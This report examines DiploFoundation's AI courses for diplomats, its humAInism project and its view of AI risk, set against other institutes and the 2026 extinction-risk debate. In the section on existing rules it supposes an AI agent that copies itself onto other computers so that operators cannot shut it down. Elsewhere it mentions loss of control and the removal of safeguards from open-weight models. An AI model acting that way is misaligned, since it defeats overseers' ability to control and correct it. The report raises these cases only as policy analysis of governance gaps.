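Foreign ministries and their academies are important clients. Mexico has sent diplomats to Diplo's online courses since 2004, with more than 800 taking part by the end of 2024, including 72 that year. Mexico, Malta and Switzerland renewed the agreement for this training in December 2024. Twenty years of repeat business is better evidence of satisfaction than a course questionnaire, but the courses cover all of diplomacy, and most of the 800 diplomats took them before the AI Campus existed.

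In April 2024 Diplo taught Kuwaiti diplomats negotiation and then AI over five days in Malta. That November it gave a three-day course on AI and diplomacy for the United Arab Emirates' diplomatic academy. Diplo has not published what either country paid.

Malta's scholarships help people whose governments can't or won't pay. The number of recipients probably rose from 76 in 2023 (26 from the small-states fund and 50 from the general one) to 174 in 2024. The 2024 annual report dates its figures, which total 174, to 2023, but the previous year's report gives the lower figures for that year. The scholarships cover Diplo's courses in general, and the reports don't specify how many recipients studied AI.

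### Competing courses

Diplo competes with other Geneva institutions that teach diplomats about AI. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, runs a *Workshop on Digital Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, which covers how diplomats use AI, along with cybersecurity, disinformation and the geopolitics of technology. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Essentials* has separate modules on governance, practical use and negotiation. Its participants also learn by building, as Diplo's do, when they design an AI assistant for complex negotiations.

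| Course | Format | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Diplo, AI Apprenticeship (2025) | Online, 8 weeks, 4–6 hours a week | €990 |
| Diplo, AI Technology, Policy and Governance (2026) | Online, 6 weeks, 5–7 hours a week | €550 |
| Diplo, AI in Diplomacy (2026) | Online, 5 weeks, 5–7 hours a week | €500 |
| UNITAR, workshop (2027) | Geneva, 2 days | $1,000 |
| Geneva Graduate Institute, AI Essentials (2026) | Geneva, three 2-day modules | CHF 880 each, CHF 2,400 for all |

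Diplo's courses cost less per hour, though much of that time is private study. They also suit officials in distant capitals, who would have to pay for flights and a Geneva hotel to attend the other two. Diplo offers a limited number of partial scholarships to applicants from developing countries. UNITAR could be the cheapest choice for a small mission already in Geneva, since it may give leftover places to mission staff for free.

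Other institutes also teach online. The Dutch institute Clingendael gave a four-day course for officials from Southeast Asia in December 2025, according to its *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026). Diplo's Apprenticeship gives people more time than any of these courses to try something, get it wrong and ask for help.

### Advanced AI and ageing lessons

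None of Diplo's AI syllabuses has a module on the safety of advanced AI. A diplomat could finish the governance course without studying how developers test a model for dangerous abilities, or why researchers worry about losing control of one. The closest topic, in the fourth module, is "narratives around AI-related risks" and how they shape international discussions. Lecturers may well cover more in class.

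Studying narratives helps diplomats understand why another state raises a particular danger, but it doesn't help them judge whether the danger is real. A delegate at an AI summit may have to respond to a proposal for testing the most capable models, which requires knowing what such tests can detect and how they fail. The published outlines of the UNITAR and Graduate Institute courses don't include this subject either, so the gap isn't limited to Diplo.

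The technical content also dates quickly. Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* for September 2027 will have four modules over nine weeks. The new outline gives more room to preparing documents, including "chunking", which means cutting them into pieces that software can search. But models can now take in far longer documents at once than they could in 2024, so an official with a small collection of texts may not need to cut them up. The outline no longer mentions AI agents, which the 2025 outline did, although agents have since become one of the main ways of using AI. Diplo has nine months to revise the outline, and lecturers can update a lesson without changing it.

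Other lessons should last longer. An assistant's answers will still depend on the documents someone chose for it, and users will still have to check the answers.

### Evidence of results

Diplo's 92% completion rate is high. Big online courses usually lose most of their students, but those courses are free and have no small groups or lecturers who notice an absence. The rate suggests that participants find Diplo's courses worth their time, but it doesn't measure whether they negotiate better afterwards or whether their ministries make better policy.

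The page for the 2025 Apprenticeship has five testimonials. Folake Olagunju of the ECOWAS Commission wrote that the course gave her the basic knowledge she was missing. Sarah Ann Cumberland, who heads a digital unit at the World Health Organization, wrote that she was no longer afraid to experiment and build agents for her work. The testimonials are believable and probably typical of satisfied participants, but Diplo chose them for a page that sells the course, and they mostly describe confidence, which can grow faster than skill.

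Diplo's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 cite no outside evaluation or systematic follow-up of graduates. Diplo did collect feedback after a 2024 course for the Organization of American States so it could improve later ones, but the report doesn't include the results.

Diplo could run a basic test of the Apprenticeship cheaply. Before the course, participants could receive the transcript of a debate and an AI-written summary containing known errors, and mark the errors they found. They could repeat the exercise with new material at the end and again six months later, when Diplo could also ask whether they still used the assistants they had built. If more eligible people apply for scholarships than Diplo can fund, it could choose among them by lot and give the same exercises to those who missed out. Motivation or a general improvement in people's knowledge of AI would then be unlikely to explain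 any difference between the two groups.

Better negotiating is harder to measure. A researcher could start with the African diplomats whom Diplo trained for the UN cybersecurity talks, because the subject was narrow and the negotiation was already under way. The researcher could compare their countries' statements before and after the training with those of similar countries that had none. But a delegation can speak more often without getting anything it wants, so the researcher would also have to check which of its proposals reached the final text.

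## The humAInism project and Diplo's view of AI risk

Diplo's course outlines give little space to the dangers of advanced AI. This fits Kurbalija's long-held view that public debate swings between utopia and catastrophe and neglects the practical questions in between. He made this complaint in November 2019, when he presented the humAInism project, and Diplo repeated it in a February 2026 essay about the Geneva AI Summit.

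### A social contract drafted by AI

Kurbalija presented humAInism at the IGF in Berlin on 27 November 2019. According to Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019), he had two aims. One was to use AI to manage the complexity of AI policy, with humans making the final decisions. The other was to feed as much human knowledge as possible into neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) and see what "new social contract" for the digital age they would produce.

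In political philosophy, a social contract is a usually imaginary agreement that explains why people should obey a government and what they get in return. Thomas Hobbes thought people gave up their natural rights to a sovereign in exchange for safety. Digital Watch's *Birth of Jean-Jacques Rousseau* explains that Rousseau, who was born in Geneva, expected more of citizens. Kurbalija's outline did not specify who the parties to a digital contract would be.

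The project was due to start in early 2020. For about six months, technology companies would feed material into the networks, and social scientists would then discuss the results.

Choosing the material was the hardest part. A network learns only from its training data, and many cultures pass on much of their knowledge by word of mouth, so the project would look for partners to write that knowledge down. But somebody would still have to choose the speakers, translate their words and decide what to leave out, and even a large collection would be tiny compared with the text already on the web. At the end of the session, Kurbalija asked the audience to suggest three books to train the networks on, though people at a UN conference were likely to name books that were already easy to find.

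The audience asked how the project could select its material objectively. Kurbalija replied that complete objectivity was impossible and that the project would rely on transparency and explainability instead. Publishing the reading list would let critics see what was missing. However, two selections made honestly could produce different contracts, and transparency alone gives no way to choose between them.

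Others asked what would happen if people didn't want the result. Kurbalija accepted that this could happen, but thought the attempt would still clarify many issues and reveal what AI could do. That is a good reason to run an experiment, but a contract also needs people's consent. Chung and Schiff distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent in *AI and the Social Contract*. People consent explicitly by voting for something, for instance, and tacitly by continuing to live under it. Consent is hypothetical if reasonable people would agree under fair conditions.

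No one has explicitly or tacitly consented to an AI's draft when it is first written. A network trained on text mostly learns what people have written often, which may differ from what they would accept after a fair discussion. This weakens a claim that could be made in the draft's defense, that it has hypothetical consent because the network learned from all of humanity. Kurbalija's rule that humans decide avoids the worst outcome. It also means that any authority would come from those humans, and the AI's text would be one proposal among others.

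In *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*, Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and senior fellow of Diplo, welcomed the project but doubted that a social contract was the right tool. He wanted to start by redefining the human condition, because people who leave translation, memory and navigation to software may lose those abilities. He also expected a split between a few coders and a majority who depended on them. He thought that programmers acting in good faith could probably prevent an AI rebellion, but that perhaps nobody could prevent people from abusing their new power.

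His worry about a powerful minority is still relevant, and Diplo now has a similar one. His confidence in good-faith programming is outdated because developers now train models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so a model can behave in ways they neither intended nor noticed.

### From an experiment to a general method

No AI-drafted contract seems to have appeared. The Boston Global Forum and the Michael Dukakis Institute announced a similarly named "Social Contract for the AI Age" on 9 September 2020, according to CAIDP's *2020 The Year in Review*. Diplo's idea was unusual because AI would do the drafting.

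By September 2020, Diplo had built a Speech Generator for diplomats who work on digital policy and cybersecurity. The user selected an opinion on each of several topics, and the program assembled a speech. It used a chain of small algorithms, including ones that found key phrases, recommended paragraphs and summarised them. A user who disliked the result could go back and adjust a step. In *GPT-3 for diplomacy?*, Höne called it an illustration rather than a full application.

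Höne, then Diplo's director of research, was comparing it with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released that June. She had not been able to test GPT-3, but suspected that diplomacy needed more specialised systems, because a model that predicts the next word would struggle to take a whole text into account. General models have since overcome most of that difficulty, and Diplo's own reporting system relies on them. Diplo still gives them extra diplomatic material, however, which partly supports her view.

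The name humAInism came to cover much more. At the 2023 IGF, Kurbalija called for "bottom-up AI" that respects different cultures' traditions, and Digital Watch's *‘Bottom-up AI and the Right to be Humanly Imperfect’* referred readers to Diplo's humAInism page for background. A year later in Riyadh, he again defended a right to be "humanly imperfect", meaning that people should keep their flaws and their freedom to decide even when software could optimise both away. His colleague Sorina Teleanu warned against attributing human traits to machines, according to Digital Watch's *Diplo Foundation explores AI’s ethical and philosophical challenges at IGF 2024*. Njegić and Đajić used a version of the name in *HumAInising Humans*, a set of Diplo slides for a talk on how AI can improve meetings.

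Diplo now defines humAInism on Digital Watch as its "holistic approach to AI", which it pursues through research, training, events, software and the arts. The approach is based on the belief that humans should remain at the centre of AI use and development.

The broader meaning of humAInism has helped Diplo in practice. Diplo still pursues the project's original 2019 aim, using AI to cope with complicated policy, through its meeting reports and chatbots. The Apprenticeship gives other people some of the same tools. Philosophy and the arts also give Diplo a reason to ask what a technology is for before teaching people how to use it.

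But the 2019 plan could be tested in a way that a holistic approach can't. Anyone can see whether a network has produced a contract and whether the contract is any good, but it is much harder to say what would show that a method including software, seminars and paintings had failed.

The original experiment would also be easy to run today, since a language model can draft a social contract in a minute. Researchers could give the same model several collections of texts, one of them rich in transcribed oral knowledge, and compare the drafts. Little change between drafts would mean that the model's earlier training determined most of the content, while large changes would mean that whoever chose the texts had most of the power. Either result would help answer the questions from the Berlin audience.

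### Existing rules and whom to call

Diplo's February 2026 essay *AI Summit in Geneva* listed ten ways Switzerland could contribute to AI and humanity. Diplo hoped the country would calm a debate between "doomers", who see AI as a threat to human existence, and "accelerationists", who want it to grow without limits.

On governance, Diplo mainly argues that states should apply existing rules, amending them where necessary, before they write new ones. Laws on intellectual property, data, human rights and trade already cover many effects of AI, and Diplo thinks governments often lack the political will to enforce them. Under this approach, much of the work would fall to organisations in Geneva. Switzerland tends to legislate only when existing law falls short.

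This is sound advice for many everyday problems. If a bank's software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank may well be breaking discrimination law, and a new AI treaty would add little. Existing authorities also have staff, procedures and the backing of courts, which a new body would take years to acquire.

The case is weaker for failures of highly capable systems. Suppose a model helps a group make a dangerous virus. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires states to prevent people on their territory from making such weapons, and criminal law would apply to the group. But the convention has no inspectors, and it doesn't specify what an AI developer must test before releasing a model. Or suppose an AI agent copies itself onto other computers and its operators can't shut it down. A court could award damages if the victims could prove who was responsible, but only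 after the harm. Trade law mostly limits how governments may treat imports, and human rights treaties bind states and apply to companies mainly through national law.

Diplo also lists regulations against autonomous weapons among the existing rules. The general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Diplo praises Switzerland for leading the negotiations on a new treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it doesn't object to new rules in principle. But the essay gives no way to tell when existing rules are no longer enough.

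Drawing on its experience of internet governance, Diplo asks a question that could help: whom can citizens, companies and countries "call" about their AI problems, and who will pick up the phone? A writer whose work a company has copied can go to court, and in many countries a person whose data has leaked can go to a data protection authority. But no international body has a duty to investigate if a small state suspects a foreign company of losing control of a model. Neither the UN's scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue can give orders to developers. The European Union has an office that supervises developers of the most capable models, but it had to pass a new law, the AI Act, to give the office that power.

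### Bringing AI closer to communities

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. In Switzerland, for example, the cantons and often the communes run the schools. Diplo wants to apply this to AI, so that people who produce knowledge in farming, tourism and other local work also develop and control the AI that uses it. It compares local knowledge to *terroir*, the soil and conditions that give a wine its character.

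Diplo's example of the technology involved is Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion weights. Its makers have published the weights and the training data. Diplo accepts that Apertus can't match the leading American and Chinese models, but considers it good enough for many uses in universities, businesses and government. A tourist office could add its own documents to such a model and keep control of them.

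Local control of this kind extends only to the last stage, adapting an existing model. Training a large model from scratch takes more computing power and expertise than a commune has, so the community depends on whoever built the model. Diplo describes bottom-up AI as feasible and affordable, which is plausible for adapting a model but much less so for building one.

Publishing a model's weights also carries a safety risk that Diplo doesn't discuss, because developers can't recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards. The danger is small for a modest model, and the gain in independence may easily justify it, but openly releasing a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid would spread the danger along with the benefits.

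A further difficulty is that Diplo worries a few companies will monopolise AI, while Kurbalija forecast in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) that AI was becoming a commodity, available from many interchangeable suppliers. The essay likewise counts more than 1,000 language models. Both views can be true if ordinary models become cheap while a few companies keep the most powerful ones. In that case, local AI would help communities with everyday work but do little to weaken that monopoly.

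### Existing, exclusion and existential risks

Diplo divides AI risks into three classes. Existing risks are harms already under way, such as disinformation and damage to jobs and education. Exclusion risks come from a few actors monopolising AI. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival. Diplo believes that attention has moved since 2023 from existential risks to existing ones, and that concern about exclusion is growing.

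Kurbalija published an earlier version of the scheme in *How can we deal with AI risks?*, the week after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It sorted the same dangers by how soon they might arrive. Lost jobs and fake videos were short-term risks, monopolies were five to ten years away, and extinction was long-term, part of what he called "the scary sci-fi stuff". He criticized governments at Bletchley for concentrating on long-term risks and ignoring medium-term ones. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also says the summit put long-term risks first.

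Kurbalija nevertheless wanted governments to address all three. For the most uncertain dangers, he recommended scenario building and the precautionary principle, which means taking protective measures before the evidence is complete. The 2026 essay has no comparable proposal for existential risk and treats it mainly as a story that frightened the public.

The newer names are clearer in one respect, because they don't imply that extinction is far away. But the history of public attention can't show which risk is largest. Governments may lose interest in a danger because it has shrunk, because something else is in the news or because dealing with it is expensive. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, and warn that the quarrel could leave both short- and long-term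 risks unmanaged. Most of what Diplo wrote about existential risk in 2026 is about the politics of risk.

Diplo also blames the "doomer narrative" of 2023 and 2024 for low trust in AI, especially in the United States. It cites a 2024 Ipsos survey that found excitement about AI in Asia and nervousness in developed countries. But the survey can't show that warnings of extinction caused this nervousness, because Americans also had reasons to worry about their jobs, their privacy and AI companies.

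The timing is also a problem for Diplo's argument. In an earlier Ipsos survey for the World Economic Forum, published in January 2022, 78% of respondents in China but only 35% in the United States thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The survey came out months before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the warnings Diplo has in mind. The warnings may have lowered trust further, but they can't have created the gap. A researcher could test their effect by showing them to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves' trust in AI.

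Low trust may also be reasonable. Diplo recommends that Switzerland promote "trust but verify", and if verification reveals serious faults, people should trust the technology less.

### Two other views of catastrophic risk

In 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems on society, took a position close to Diplo's and defended it in more detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to making superintelligence (AI far better than people at most mental tasks) the centre of policy. They think this focus encourages governments to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and to ask how to make it safe when they could still ask whether to build it.

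Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, if trillions of people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh any present injustice. The two reply that the probabilities in such calculations are personal guesses about something unprecedented, and that the calculations can't account for dignity and rights. They add that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but that longtermists give this possibility less attention because it is harder to model.

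These are good reasons to distrust an exact figure for the risk of extinction. They are weaker reasons to set the subject aside, because concern about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would mean an average of more than 80 million deaths among people alive now. Nobody can measure that chance the way they can measure the odds of a coin toss, but governments also prepare for nuclear war without knowing reliably how often to expect one.

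*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 report by Ebner, Jamal and two colleagues, starts from the opposite concern. They wrote it as an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, using expert surveys and interviews. The report defines catastrophic risks as severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harms, ranging from loss of control over AI to mass disinformation. The experts considered such risks urgent and ranked military use as the most severe.

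People who answer a survey on catastrophic AI risk probably worry about it more than most specialists do, so their urgency is unsurprising. The reasons they gave for governments being unprepared are more useful. They blamed a lack of political priority, which supports Diplo's point about political will. They also blamed a lack of legal authority and technical knowledge, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that existing rules are mostly sufficient.

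Ebner and colleagues draw on Diplo's work to propose informal diplomacy, meaning flexible discussions outside formal negotiations that build trust and include companies, researchers and civil society. They expect states to cooperate first on training, reports of AI incidents and a shared classification of risks, none of which requires a government to reveal sensitive technical details. They see these steps as preparation for binding rules, not a replacement for them.

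Diplo could do much of this without changing its character. It already trains officials and brings rival governments together. A common system for reporting incidents would help with existing risks as well as catastrophic ones.

### The debate in late 2026

Seven months after Diplo's essay, renewed public interest in extinction surged when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which Tom's Hardware reported under the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This was his personal judgement, and he considered current models low-risk. Still, that decade falls within the period that Kurbalija had assigned to monopolies in 2023, when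 he classed extinction as a distant danger.

The surge also drew sceptics. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He defined risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and the vulnerability of what is exposed to it. He thought "AI" was too vague to count as a hazard and that more mundane losses were far more likely.

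He is right to ask for a precise hazard. But his formula doesn't make extinction a minor concern, because everyone would be exposed. It shows which details are missing, such as the abilities a system would need to cause a disaster and the defences that would prevent one. Researchers can investigate both without settling on a probability of doom.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. It isn't clear whether Diplo has revised its views in response to this proposal or to the September warnings.

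The proposal is a difficult case for a policy of applying existing rules first. No trade or human rights treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. Existing law could even obstruct the proposal, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to hold back their products. Diplo's concern about exclusion also applies. If a few companies choose the limits and judge one another's safeguards, countries without a leading AI developer will have no say in a decision that affects their survival, and no one to contact if a company breaks the agreement.
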